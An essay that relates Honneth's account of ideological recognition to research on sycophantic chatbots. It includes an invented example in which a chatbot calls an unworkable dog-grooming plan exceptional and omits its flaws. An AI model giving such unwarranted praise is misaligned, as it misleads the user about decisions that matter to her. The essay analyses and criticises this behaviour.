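# Flattering chatbots and Honneth's concept of ideological recognition

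## What is recognition, and what is a sycophantic chatbot?

Recognition, in social philosophy, means affirming a person's value, in attitude and conduct, because of qualities they have. The German philosopher Axel Honneth built a theory of society on this idea. He later argued that some recognition is ideological, meaning that it leads people to take on tasks or roles willingly while they lack the conditions to live out the value they are praised for. Sycophancy, in research on artificial intelligence, is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its users beyond what the facts or the users' conduct warrant. Researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work, though ideological recognition and sycophancy are both flawed forms of praise.

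An invented case shows where recognition and sycophancy overlap. A woman who wants to leave her office job writes a plan for a mobile dog-grooming business, pastes it into a chatbot and asks for an opinion. She would work alone from one van and groom forty dogs a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves twelve minutes per dog, including driving time. The plan gives no figure for insurance and doesn't mention competitors. The reply begins, "This is an exceptional plan. You clearly have the instincts of a real founder." It then gives some tips about painting the van, without mentioning how little time she would have for each dog.

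An engineer who works on chatbots would ask whether the praise depends on the quality of the plan. Would the chatbot have given the same reply if the woman had pasted in a better plan, or had said this one was a rival's? If the praise depends on who is asking, the engineer looks for the cause in the training. A recognition theorist would first ask which of the woman's qualities the reply affirms, and by whose standards. The theorist would also ask how she will see herself tomorrow, and whether anyone, such as a lender or a customer, will actually treat her as a founder. These questions are vaguer than the engineer's, which has the great advantage of a measurable answer, but they concern why anyone would care about the measurement.

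### Recognition and the relation to self

Recognising someone takes more than identifying them. To recognise a man as a nurse, I must also value him for being one, and often, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* entry, I take on an obligation to treat him accordingly. The concept has a psychological side as well as this moral one. Most theories of recognition hold that people cannot form a workable view of themselves without others.

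Honneth takes this claim from the young Hegel and the American social psychologist George Herbert Mead. As Ikäheimo (2022) reconstructs it in *Recognition and the Human Life-Form*, a child first learns to see itself through the eyes of the people around it, then internalises their judgments and expectations. This produces a relation to self, meaning how a person regards their own needs, rights and abilities. Adults still need recognition to keep that relation a good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, people can cope without recognition from everyone, because they can draw on a happy childhood, comrades in the same struggle, or even an imagined future society that will see their worth. How much a single flattering reply affects someone must therefore depend partly on how many other sources of recognition they have.

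Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition, each of which supports a different part of a person's relation to self. One is love, which in *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition* (Honneth 1995) means all close bonds, including those between friends and between parents and children. His account of love draws on the paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott. The infant begins in something like a merged state with its mother. When she turns back to the rest of her life, the infant discovers that it does not control her, and it hits and bites. If she withstands this without taking revenge or withdrawing her love, the child learns that a separate person, with a will of her own, still cares for it. It can then bear to be alone. Honneth calls the result basic self-confidence, which is trust that one's needs matter and that one may voice them. The mother's independence matters because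 care from something the child controlled would teach it nothing about its own worth.

Legal respect concerns what people have in common. A modern legal order gives everyone the same basic rights on the assumption that everyone is capable of moral responsibility, and people who hold such rights can make claims on others as equals. The corresponding relation to self is self-respect. Honneth borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a prosperous society without rights and concluded that its members would lack the standing to demand anything. Honneth admits that self-respect is hard to observe except where it is missing, so he turns for evidence to the American civil rights movement, whose writers described the shame that legal inferiority produced. Ikäheimo thinks the link between rights and self-respect is looser than Honneth makes it, because small children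 hold rights too, and an adult can hold them without ever feeling like someone with a say over the rules.

Social esteem, the remaining form, concerns the traits and abilities in which people differ. It supports self-esteem, the confidence that others will value one's achievements. Honneth argues that esteem depends on shared values, because an ability can count as a contribution only if it serves a goal people share. In societies of fixed estates, honour went to the group, and individuals earned it by living as their rank required. Modern societies esteem individuals, and people continually argue about what deserves esteem, including whether housework counts as work.

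Praise is mostly a form of esteem. The reply to the dog groomer gives her no rights, and its warmth is hardly a friend's care. It is a verdict on her plan and her instincts. Esteem is also the form of recognition that can most clearly be too generous. Nobody has more basic legal standing than a person should have, and a mother's love does not depend on merit, but calling a plan exceptional makes a claim about the plan. Nancy Fraser, a critic of Honneth, read him as saying that everybody is morally entitled to esteem. Ikäheimo corrects her, saying that Honneth wants each person to have a fair chance to earn it, on the assumption that the person has something worth esteeming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mediocre painter who expects others to see him as a genius. An honest verdict will hurt him but does not wrong him. The same entry reports an argument, from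 the debate about valuing other cultures, that esteem without accurate knowledge of its object is not real esteem and is also insulting.

Hegel had already given a reason to care about who gives the esteem. In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), he describes two people who each want the other to acknowledge them as free, and who fight to the death over it. One of them prefers to live, submits, and becomes the other's bondsman. The winner now has the other's deference, but it does not give him what he fought for, because it comes from someone dependent on him. Hegel calls such recognition "one-sided and unequal". In *Hegel on the Master-Slave Relation*, Siep (2014) explains the problem as the master never obtaining unforced recognition; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the master does not consider a mere slave a competent judge. The French interpreter Alexandre Kojève, quoted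 in *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*, thought mastery "an existential impasse". Some scholars deny that the passage is about social relations and read master and bondsman as two sides of a single mind, a reading that Siep rejects. On the social reading, praise fails to satisfy when it comes from someone who cannot refuse it or whose judgment one does not respect. But the master knows that his bondsman depends on him, whereas the dog groomer may well take the chatbot for an expert, and in that case Hegel's story gives no reason to expect that she will be disappointed.

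### What counts as sycophancy

People who flatter usually have a motive, such as winning a post or making a sale. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the chatbot, which has no such motive and flatters because of its training data, the objectives developers optimise for, and design choices. They also point to a difference that bears on esteem. Human flattery often has witnesses, who may show that they doubt it, whereas a chatbot normally praises one person in private, with nobody else there to question the praise.

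Early definitions of sycophancy had little to do with praise. The popular one, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is a model's tendency to favor answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition works well when there is a fact to check, as when a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model gives way, but it works badly for the grooming plan, because nobody can look up whether a plan is exceptional. Researchers have therefore widened the term, and they still disagree about its limits. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgment shifts with signals from the user, from social sycophancy, which covers excessive praise, validation and the quiet acceptance of a user's framing. Social sycophancy protects the user's self-image and can occur even when the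 model's underlying judgment doesn't change. There is broad agreement that substantive sycophancy is bad, but *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* is more cautious about social sycophancy, which it judges by context.

The caution is reasonable, because much of what looks like flattery is ordinary good manners. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a rule for drawing the line. A reply counts as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions together:

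- the user has given a cue, openly or by implication, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves;
- the reply moves towards that cue, for instance by endorsing it, by offering praise without grounds, or by leaving out a correction;
- the move costs something in what they call epistemic integrity, meaning grounding in fact, scrutiny of premises, honest uncertainty and the like.

The grooming reply meets all three. The woman presents the plan as her own way out of an office job, and the chatbot affirms her as a founder without mentioning that her schedule is impossible. If it had thanked her for sharing the plan, granted that leaving a steady job takes nerve, and then done the division to show her the problem, the reply would have been warm and polite but not sycophantic by this rule. It would also not be sycophantic to agree that her suburb has no groomer if that is true, or to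 revise a judgment once she explains that she has hired two assistants. Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on only 48 items, and they call the evidence preliminary. I would not rely on it for borderline cases, but it is the clearest available statement of what separates sycophancy from kindness. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) makes a related point about measurement: two models with the same sycophancy score may agree with users for quite different reasons, so a fix for one may not work on the other.

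Praise needs separate treatment, since a model can contradict a user and still gush over her. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, count as praise any positive evaluation of the user, of how she went about something, or of what she produced. "I understand why you feel that way" therefore does not qualify. Their measure of excess is, in essence,

excess = max(0, P − W)

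where P is the amount of praise in the reply and W the amount that the situation warrants. W rises with the gap between the quality of the contribution and what one would expect from that person. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has got a sum right. Said to an engineer about a similar sum, it is too much. A reply that falls short of W scores zero, so coldness never counts as sycophancy. (The full version computes the excess separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and then adds the results with different weights.) A beginner's business plan may warrant more encouragement than a consultant would deserve for the same page, though hardly the word "exceptional".

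This all depends on W, which is a judgment of value. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether outsiders could recognise excessive praise by giving examples to two American schoolteachers with more than thirty years in the classroom. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers scored 0.58 with each other and an average of 0.45 with the researchers. So people roughly agree on what counts as excessive, but there is a good deal of room for dispute over borderline cases. The researchers accept this and leave the standard adjustable for other cultures and settings. They took their framework from the psychology of praise, but W plays much the same role as the shared values in Honneth's account of esteem, because it determines what a person can fairly receive credit for. An engineer has to give W a number, while Honneth is interested in who gets to set it.

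One common source of sycophancy is preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have a model that can already produce text generate several answers to the same request. People, or a second model trained to predict their ratings, rate the answers, and the developers adjust the first model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The model may become sycophantic without anyone intending it, just because raters generally like being told they are right.

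The dog groomer has received praise that nobody quite intended, for a plan that will not work, from a product that a company has an interest in her using. Whether this is ideological recognition in Honneth's sense depends on his test of whether, beyond the words of praise, the conditions for living up to them exist. If it is, even partly, what does calling it that add, when engineers already have a name for the behaviour and the beginnings of a way to measure it?

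## When does praise become ideological, according to Honneth?

Honneth's test comes from *Recognition as Ideology* (Honneth, 2007), an essay first published in German in 2004. It starts from a complaint about the kind of theory he himself defends. Over the previous two decades, many political movements had come to state their demands in terms of recognition, while doubts had grown about whether the concept could still serve to criticise anything. Honneth writes that people now live in "a culture of affirmation", where public praise is often mere rhetoric and a substitute for something better. The worry is that when officials or employers praise a group for some quality, its members come to think well of themselves and therefore settle more willingly into the position they already hold.

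Honneth wants to say when praise is ideological and when it is not. He cannot answer "never", because history offers too many examples, or "always", because his own theory would then have no standard for criticising a society. He proceeds largely by elimination. He finds that several plausible ways of identifying ideological praise fail, and the one he keeps depends on a point about recognition that he makes early on and then seems to drop.

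### Althusser's challenge

The French Marxist Louis Althusser had, in effect, argued that recognition is always ideological. His argument relies on a double meaning in the French word *subjectivation*: to become a subject is also to become subject to something. As Honneth summarises it, people become aware of their own rights and responsibilities only by coming under a system of rules and labels that gives them a social identity. In an invented example, the state sends a young man call-up papers that address him as a citizen, with a citizen's standing and duties, and he accepts both when he reports to the barracks. For Althusser, being addressed in this way also gives him a unity he did not have on his own, so there was no complete person beforehand whom the state could have recognised well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Althusser's state as giving its citizens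 a choice between obedience and the loss of social existence.

On Althusser's account, recognition means repeatedly addressing people in ritual form until they understand themselves in just the way the established order requires. It makes no difference what the praise is for. Honneth points out that Althusser only sketched the argument and applied it only to the organs of the state. He also doubts that Althusser meant "ideology" as a criticism, since the word may simply describe how societies produce people who fit in.

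The American philosopher Judith Butler developed Althusser's sketch into a fuller theory with the help of Jacques Lacan's psychoanalysis. *Reconocimiento e ideología en Axel Honneth* groups Butler with Althusser and Michel Foucault as thinkers who hold that people gain a practical identity by answering the call of the law, and bind themselves to the law by answering. This makes resistance hard to explain, because people would have to reject the categories that make them who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butler answers that norms stay in force only if people keep reaffirming them. Each time, people can do so a little differently, which changes the norm slightly and may change them as well. Butler therefore leaves more room for change than Althusser does, although everyone still starts from an identity they did not choose.

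The challenge is especially serious for Honneth because he had looked for injustice in humiliation and neglect, which deny people the recognition they need to become autonomous. In his theory, domination therefore meant withholding recognition, and recognition could never be a tool of domination. Honneth calls this a "presumption of innocence", in the English wording that *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming (2026)* quotes. If Althusser is even partly right, the presumption no longer holds, and a movement that demands more recognition for its members may be asking for what keeps them subordinate.

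Honneth disagrees with Althusser but does not refute him. In a footnote he traces their disagreement to a basic view of social life. Althusser thinks people cannot, even in principle, gain more control over how they live, because no norms they could live under leave room for it. Honneth follows the sociologist Émile Durkheim in thinking that some rules of recognition leave individuals more room than others, and that we can compare them. He says this difference goes too deep to settle in the essay. The rest of the argument therefore assumes that others' affirmation can, at least sometimes, make people freer. A reader who sides with Althusser will not find the test convincing, because on Althusser's view there is no genuine recognition for it to identify.

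### The servant, the housewife and the soldier

Honneth accepts that praise has often served domination. He gives the example of "Uncle Tom", the enslaved servant whose pride in constant praise for his servile virtues makes him a compliant member of a slave society. For centuries, churches, parliaments and the mass media praised women as good mothers and housewives, and women kept a self-image that suited the division of labour between the sexes. Public admiration for the brave soldier kept producing men who "willingly went to war in pursuit of glory and adventure", as *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming* quotes him. Slave societies and armies also used much force, but Honneth's point is that the praise worked without it. People heard the same formulas repeatedly and came to esteem themselves in those terms, and this esteem motivated them to submit.

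Honneth thinks these cases look easy only because they are in the past. He asks his readers to imagine themselves back in each period. The servant may have drawn some inner independence from his master's esteem, even though the master esteemed him for submitting. Women who could not take up work or public roles outside the home at least found public recognition as caring mothers, which may have made up for part of the contempt they faced. Some of the soldiers had no work or qualifications and no standing where they lived, and the cult of heroism gave them a circle in which they could earn a reputation. In each case, praise that now looks like pure ideology may have brought real self-esteem to people with few other sources of it.

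Ideological praise has to make people think better of themselves in order to work, so that effect can't distinguish it from other praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some authors count even the recognition of a dutiful maid as good, because it strengthens her sense of worth and is clearly better than misrecognition, while others regret that it weakens her will to resist. The same recognition could have both effects on her.

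Honneth treats protest as evidence that praise is ideological, but the absence of protest shows very little, since ideological praise is supposed to produce contentment. If people in the past rebelled against a form of praise, a historian has grounds for calling it mere ideology in that period. If people today say that a form of praise confines or stereotypes them, a critic has a first reason for suspicion. Later generations can judge the distant past by standards that nearly everyone has come to accept. People judging their own time cannot rely on such standards, and they cannot tell from the praise itself whether it is ideological, because it looks like a compliment.

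### What an act of recognition involves

Whether people take pride in praise or protest against it doesn't establish whether the praise is ideological, so Honneth returns to the question of what recognition is. He works from four premises that he thinks are now widely accepted.

For Honneth, to recognize people is to affirm their positive qualities. He treats this sense as basic because it is the main meaning of the German word *Anerkennung*, but he does not deny that it may be connected with the other senses of the English and French words.

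Recognition also requires action, not only words. *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming* quotes a description of it as an "attitude realised in concrete action". People have good reason to believe an affirmation only when they see someone act on it. A manager who calls a colleague's judgment excellent but never consults her has not fully recognised her. Honneth later bases his test on this premise.

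Honneth also reserves the word "recognition" for gestures, speech acts and institutional measures whose primary purpose is in some way to affirm the existence of another person or group. He gives the example of a person who badly wants to play chess regularly with someone in particular. The wish probably shows a high opinion of the partner's intellect, but its main aim is to play chess, so Honneth does not count it as recognition. This strict rule excludes much of the appreciation that people show each other while pursuing something else, and it would seem to exclude a shop assistant who admires a customer's taste in order to sell him a coat.

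The remaining premise is that love, legal respect and social esteem are all forms of this one attitude.

Honneth concludes, against Althusser, that such behaviour is plainly positive. It lets people identify with their own qualities and so gain in autonomy.

### Whether praise creates value or finds it

Honneth considers two accounts of how recognition relates to the value it affirms. Suppose a hospital ward praises a night nurse for her calm. On the first account, the praise attributes to her a standing she did not have until her colleagues gave it to her. On the second, the praise responds to a calm she already had and makes it count in public. Honneth thinks each account captures something, but he chooses the second, the response model of recognition.

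Honneth rejects the attribution model because it leaves no way for recognition to be mistaken. If a nurse's value exists only once her colleagues praise it, they could just as well have praised her obedience, and nobody could say they had misjudged her. One could require people to attribute value properly, for instance by a fair procedure, but Honneth replies that the concept of recognition would then lose its moral content and amount to little more than a sociological theory of labelling. On the response model, people recognise others for reasons they could state if asked. These reasons lie in qualities the other person has, and can be good or bad.

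The response model seems to require values that exist whatever anyone thinks, which is a problem because Honneth does not believe in such values and does not expect his readers to. He settles on what he calls a moderate value realism. In a 2002 reply to critics, quoted in *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming*, he describes values as "lifeworld certitudes whose character can undergo historical revision". The lifeworld is everything that members of a culture take for granted in daily life. Children learn to perceive valuable qualities in people much as they learn to hear that a remark is rude. They experience the quality as really there, although a child brought up three centuries earlier might not have noticed it.

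When people learn to perceive another person's worth, they also learn how to behave towards that person, and above all to hold back their own self-interest. Honneth relies on Immanuel Kant, who held that the awareness of a value checks our self-love. Someone who sees worth in another person has a motive to act with regard to that person's wishes and needs, and this is why Honneth counts recognition as a moral act.

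Honneth sees that relativism threatens the response model as much as the attribution model. People who grew up in a slaveholding society learned to perceive servility as a virtue in a slave, so if values are whatever a culture teaches its members to perceive, the master who praised his servant responded correctly. Honneth answers with a strong idea of progress. He holds that the history of recognition has a "definite direction", a phrase *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming* cites, because each further quality that people learn to value makes it easier for human beings to identify with their abilities and become more autonomous. People at a later stage can therefore judge an earlier culture deficient. Honneth only outlines this idea and refers to his other writings for the details, but he needs it to say that the master's esteem was a mistake and not just a custom of its time.

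### How institutions recognise people

So far the account concerns one person recognising another, but ideologies usually come from institutions. Honneth recalls that Karl Marx traced misleading beliefs to the form of the labour contract, not to what individual employers told their workers. If ideological recognition exists, then institutions must be able to recognise people too.

Honneth thinks that some institutions embody recognition directly. The modern small family expresses the value of human beings as creatures with needs, and modern law expresses their standing as free and equal. Other institutions express recognition indirectly, as a side effect of their routines. Rules about pay, sick leave and holidays contain an idea of what workers in a given trade are worth, and the way a hospital handles its patients contains an idea of what patients are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of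 Philosophy reports broad agreement that an institution such as a constitution can also disrespect people, because it expresses and reinforces the attitudes of those who designed or maintain it.

Honneth thinks most such rules come from recognition that people already practise in everyday life. But an organisation may also be the first to discover or create a valuable quality in people, and write it into its rules and procedures before people recognise it in everyday life. Honneth suspects that ideological recognition mostly arises in this second way, from the top down.

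It is hard to reconcile the chess example with counting a pay scale or a hospital routine as even a deposit of recognition. Both have a different main aim, and in the chess example an affirmation that merely accompanied another aim did not count as recognition. The same problem arises with the employer who praises staff so that they will work harder. Honneth does not discuss the conflict. He may think that an institution's rules can carry recognition without any single person intending it, but he does not explain how this is compatible with requiring affirmation to be the primary aim.

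### Why ideological praise is believable

Honneth argues that ideological recognition must be fairly reasonable, because otherwise it could not make people take on burdens willingly. He therefore also rejects a test that the response model suggests. Since genuine recognition responds rationally to valuable qualities, the test would count recognition as ideological when it is irrational, praising people for qualities they lack or that have no value.

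Honneth's first condition is that the recognition must be positive, because ideological recognition works by including people. Racism and misogyny are ideologies too, but they exclude the people they target. They deny those people's value and damage their self-image, so they cannot motivate them through pride.

The praise must also be credible to those who receive it. First, it must be relevant to what they do. It makes little sense to praise a police officer for his arithmetic, or a gifted mathematician for her physical strength, because neither ability has anything to do with the job. Second, it must reflect current values. People can identify with praise only if it uses the "evaluative vocabulary of the present", a phrase that *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming* quotes. Honneth thinks that a woman praised today for her virtues as a housewife will hardly gain lasting self-esteem from it,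 since that ideal has lost its standing. His own historical example would therefore no longer work as ideology, though critics have disputed this claim.

Honneth uses the same point to separate ideological recognition from what other writers call normalising recognition, which ties people to a narrow and outdated identity that they find restrictive. People will not volunteer because of an identity they find restrictive. If they do not complain, a critic who still calls the recognition normalising has to assume that they would reject the way they are described "if they indeed knew all the details".

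Honneth adds another condition, which he qualifies with "perhaps". The praise should be contrastive, singling out a new value or special achievement so that people feel distinguished. *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming* reads this as a requirement to mark out a group identity, but Honneth's condition is broader, since the contrast can be with the past or with the surrounding society. He infers that merely extending an existing form of recognition to people who lacked it does not have the required effect. When a parliament gives a group the rights that everyone else already has, the group's members gain something important, but nothing sets them apart, so Honneth thinks they lack the special motive for willing submission.

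These conditions mean that a critic cannot expose ideological recognition by showing that its recipients are foolish to believe it, because their reasons for believing it come from values their whole society shares. Legitimate recognition has also grown out of shared values, which makes the critic's task harder. Honneth describes its history as a series of shifts of emphasis within a few general principles. People appealed to love when they argued for the welfare of children, and later for women's need for independence. They appealed to legal equality when they brought neglected situations before the courts, and they still argue over what counts as an achievement. Each time, somebody applied an accepted principle to something it had overlooked. A new form of praise that suits employers may be ideology or the latest of these shifts, and a critic cannot tell which from its wording or from how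 people receive it.

### Advertising, and the employee as entrepreneur

Honneth first considers advertising, which he thinks resembles ideological recognition only up to a point. An advertisement presents an attractive picture of a certain kind of person and invites a group to live up to it. It succeeds when they can do so only with the product. Audiences generally watch advertisements with the mental reservation that these are fictions, and as long as they do, the picture does not change how they live. When they lose this reservation, advertising does shape their conduct, and it then has the same sort of power as ideological recognition. Honneth calls this power "regulative" and links it to Foucault, for whom power can produce behaviour as well as repress it. People adopt the conduct because it brings self-esteem and public approval.

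The comparison with advertising still gives no test for ideological recognition. Advertising depends on rhetoric, but rhetoric can't be the test, because movements with a just cause also need slogans and symbols to be noticed. Honneth therefore turns from purely conceptual argument to a case. He could have chosen the new esteem for housework or the claims of cultural minorities, but he picks a case that appears purely ideological, hoping to see what marks it as ideology.

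The case comes from the management literature of the time, in which writers had stopped calling employees "wage-workers" and begun to call them "creative entrepreneurs". *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming* quotes these English terms, but the German expression is more exact and describes the employee as an entrepreneur of his or her own labour power. According to these writers, flatter hierarchies, more independent teams and greater control over one's own tasks would let people see their work as an expression of their abilities. Employees were to treat a job as a vocation rather than a necessity, and to regard any change of post or working conditions as their own decision, made for the sake of the work itself. Every qualified employee could now earn esteem for flexibility, creativity and initiative, which had been the virtues of the business owner.

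Honneth finds it natural to suspect that calling employees entrepreneurs has a hidden function. Over the same period, firms had made work more flexible and governments had deregulated it, and both changes required people who could market themselves and accept heavier or less predictable workloads. The new name helps to produce such people. But he insists that this suspicion still has to be proven, and his own conditions make that harder. If the name works as recognition, employees have good reasons to apply it to themselves. They value self-realisation, and they may well gain self-respect. A critic would be wrong to tell them that they are deceived about what is worth wanting.

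### The gap between promise and fulfilment

Honneth returns to the premise that recognition takes conduct as well as words. Between two people, that conduct is how one treats the other. When an institution recognises a whole category of people, it has to change legal provisions, set up other forms of political representation, or redistribute resources. Credibility therefore has a material side in addition to the evaluative side that the earlier conditions described. Those who receive the praise can be really convinced that others now recognise them in a new way only if something changes in how people behave or how institutions run.

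Honneth takes this idea from the philosopher of language J. L. Austin, who studied utterances that perform an act, such as "I bet you five pounds". These utterances are neither true nor false, but they can fail, and the success of some depends on what happens afterwards. Honneth treats an act of recognition similarly, because affirming a person's value carries an evaluative promise about how others will treat that person and what he or she will be able to do. Material fulfilment is the conduct, rules or resources that fulfil this promise.

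For Honneth, recognition is ideological when there is a structural gap between its evaluative promise and the material fulfilment of that promise. The gap is structural when the institutions behind the praise cannot provide the conditions people need to live out the quality they are praised for, because doing so would be incompatible with the dominant social order.

Honneth calls praise ideological when an institution is structurally unable to provide what the praise promises. Suppose a bank tells its branch clerks that they are now entrepreneurs, and one of them takes this seriously and asks for authority over small loans and time to train. Her manager may simply forget the request, in which case he has broken a promise and she can complain. The board may have approved the training but not yet started it. Or the bank may be saving money because clerks now bear the risk of a bad quarter without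 any say over loans, and its competitors may do the same. Only this last case meets Honneth's description, because none of these banks could give clerks an entrepreneur's powers without abandoning the arrangement that the new title was meant to make acceptable.

Honneth thinks that the employees in his own example are in that situation. The new form of address contains a promise to recognise more individuality and inner motivation at work, but it comes without the institutional measures that would let people realise those values, and working conditions stay as they were. Employees have to simulate inner motives, flexibility and talents that their education and training never equipped them to develop. This is a heavier burden than the old one, because an employee treated as a wage-worker is at least free to find the work dull without pretending otherwise.

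Honneth said at the start that ideological recognition must have an "irrational kernel", as *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming* quotes him, and he can now say where it lies. The values in the praise and the reasons for accepting them are sound, but it is irrational to begin an act of recognition, which consists partly in conduct, and stop at the symbols. He calls this a "second level rationality deficit". He thinks the same diagnosis fits the talk of "civic work" that was fashionable when he wrote. That talk also gave a social group a symbolic distinction that could encourage new kinds of willing submission, while nobody introduced the corresponding institutional measures.

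Zurn (2014), in *Social Pathologies as Second-Order Disorders*, offers an explanation for why people go on believing ideological praise even though it lacks the material side of credibility. He argues that ideological recognition works only if people are unable to understand that the social conditions are missing. To explain this blindness, he contrasts two errors. A person who thinks that the morning star and the evening star are different bodies will drop the belief once someone explains the mistake. A person who thinks that wealth under capitalism depends entirely on initiative, and not on how much capital one has, tends to dismiss counterexamples as exceptions or biased information. The second error is widespread, serves certain interests, and draws support from the way society shapes beliefs.

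Zurn's concept is thus narrower than one based on the gap alone. A clerk who sees that her title is empty has received bad recognition, but by his account not ideological recognition, because the title will not lead her to submit. He also expects the critic to point out the gap and explain which social mechanisms hide it. Honneth says little about those mechanisms in his essay, but he implies something close to Zurn's condition, since praise that people do not believe could not move them in the way he describes.

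The test is meant to be used before the outcome is known, and Honneth warns against applying it too confidently. He does not want to encourage critics to suspect a hidden interest behind all praise. A gap between promise and fulfilment may only be a delay. People often take time to show a new respect in how they behave, and institutions take even longer. A government that declares disabled children equal members of the ordinary school will need years to rebuild staircases and train teachers, and until then its declaration will look much like an empty one. Honneth reserves the word "ideology" for institutional patterns of praise that lack any prospect of material fulfilment. He sets no time limit and does not say what would count as a prospect, so whoever applies the test has to judge whether anything is under way that might close the gap, and whether it could close under the existing social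 order. His own judgments are therefore provisional. If pay or pension rights had followed the praise of civic work a few years later, he would have had to withdraw that example.

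## Can Honneth's test tell ideological from genuine recognition?

Under Honneth's test, praise is ideological when it carries a promise the existing order cannot fulfil. In 2010 the American philosopher Amy Allen described a child who gets everything her parents' praise promises but who, Allen argues, still grows up subordinate. Several later critics start from this example.

### Elizabeth

*Recognizing domination* (2010) describes a five-year-old girl called Elizabeth. Angella (2017), in *Bridging the gap between Critical Theory and Critique of Power*, quotes Allen's description of her loving parents, who talk with her about her day, hug her, buy her stuffed animals and dolls, encourage her ballet, and tell her how sweet and well behaved she is. They don't intend to hold her back, but their praise follows the usual ideas about girls, which Disney films repeat. According to Matthew Rutherford's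 *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming*, she comes to worry constantly about her looks, put relationships before achievements, and do what people in authority want, though she is also fairly content. In Allen's phrase, she has received recognition and a subordinating gender ideology "in a single stroke".

Allen's main objection is that Honneth's theory cannot make sense of subordination that leads to no struggle. Honneth had usually found domination by listening to people who protest against it, and Elizabeth does not protest. Angella thinks this objection goes too far, since a social scientist, or a woman reflecting on her own upbringing, can notice domination before anybody fights it. That is true, but they would need a way to tell that what they have noticed is domination, and the gap between promise and fulfilment was supposed to provide it.

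Allen sees no gap here because, she says, women who conform to traditional femininity gain materially, mainly by marrying wealthy men, while women who do not conform meet resistance. Rutherford agrees with her but finds this evidence weak, because conforming women also suffer sexism and abuse, and many do not marry wealthy men. He argues instead that the praise promised Elizabeth either love and care or some public esteem for being feminine, and that she gets both. She will get less esteem than a man does, but Rutherford counts equality with men as a separate promise.

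A defender of Honneth could dispute that last step. In his account, a child learns through love that her needs matter and that she may voice them. If Elizabeth learns that approval comes to girls who make no demands, she misses part of what love should give her, and the gap reappears. But the promise in praise is seldom explicit, so a critic could read into it whatever the recipient turned out to lack. He would then find a gap everywhere, and would only be confirming what he had already decided.

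### Honneth's answer in Frankfurt

Honneth, Allen and the philosopher Maeve Cooke discussed the problem in Frankfurt in April 2010 and published their discussion as *A conversation between Axel Honneth, Amy Allen and Maeve Cooke* (2010). The closest account of Honneth's reply is in Grosso's *Anerkennung und Macht* (2020), a dissertation that Honneth examined. Honneth accepted Allen's point that ideological recognition can bring material fulfilment, but gave a different reason for condemning it. In the words Rutherford quotes, Elizabeth's recognition is "bad because it is historically superseded".

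The reply relies on the response model, which allows recognition to be mistaken about what is valuable. Honneth thinks that, since feminism, nobody can reasonably defend in public the norms by which Elizabeth's parents praise her, so they misrecognise her even if the praise makes her feel good. He bases this verdict on an "institutionalised We" rather than on the judgement of any particular group. Grosso explains this "We" as the standards that a society treats as justified and needs in order to reproduce itself, such as individual freedom in liberal democracies.

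This test differs from the one in *Recognition as Ideology*. In that essay, the values in ideological praise were sound, and the fault was that they went unfulfilled. Honneth had also argued that people would not believe praise that used outdated values, but Elizabeth believes her parents even though they use one.

She is not unusual. Allen points to how American popular culture presents women. Rutherford adds the "tradwives" who perform traditional housewifery on social media and present it as desirable, and the young men who follow the influencer Andrew Tate. Old norms can also be expressed in current vocabulary, as in Rutherford's example of "choice feminism", which presents a traditional role as emancipated simply because a woman chose it.

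If the fault lies in the values, the critic has to know which values are objective. Honneth relies on his idea of progress, in which people keep applying accepted principles to cases they had overlooked. Rutherford replies that people can also extend a principle in ideological directions, and that nothing guarantees the emancipatory readings will prevail. He also thinks a belief in progress gives new norms an advantage they may not deserve. For example, someone who objects to calling employees entrepreneurs may simply look old-fashioned. Critics also judge the direction of history from their own place in it, which tempts them to see it as leading up to themselves.

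These difficulties do not affect every case equally. Equality between women and men is by now a settled commitment of liberal institutions, and praising girls for docility fairly clearly conflicts with it. The reply is weakest for new kinds of praise, where institutions have not yet settled anything, and those are the kinds Honneth wanted a test for.

Angella reports that, for Honneth, if all women in the early nineteenth century had felt positively recognised in their roles, the roles would not have been domination for them at the time. Only people today, who can claim to have made moral progress, could call those roles domination. A critic can condemn a form of recognition from within a society only if at least a few of its members experience it as a denial of freedom or recognition. The awkward consequence is that an ideology that satisfied everyone would escape criticism for as long as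 it lasted.

Grosso rejects Honneth's reply, though he says Allen and Cooke accepted it. Any upbringing opens some identities to a child and closes others. Honneth, Allen and Cooke agreed that this restricts the child but does not dominate her, whereas Grosso thinks that determining which identities someone can have is already a way of dominating them. He can say so because he uses "domination" neutrally, to mean control over people. But parents who teach a child to read also shape who she can become, and Grosso's definition alone does not explain why praising her docility is worse.

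### Disputes about fulfilment

Honneth's test gives a less clear result than he thought, even for the employee as entrepreneur, the case that suits him best. Dagmar Wilhelm, in a 2018 book on Honneth that Rutherford cites, points out that material changes can accompany ideological recognition. Deregulation brought more flexible work, which by its supporters' standards gives people more autonomy and new chances of self-realisation. If a bank that calls its clerks entrepreneurs replaces their fixed hours with shifts they can accept or refuse week by week, it will say that it has given them an entrepreneur's freedom, but a clerk who can't be sure of next month's rent will disagree. Honneth's test is to compare the promise with its fulfilment, but the bank and the clerk disagree about what would fulfil it, and the new way of talking about work may already have influenced the standard they use.

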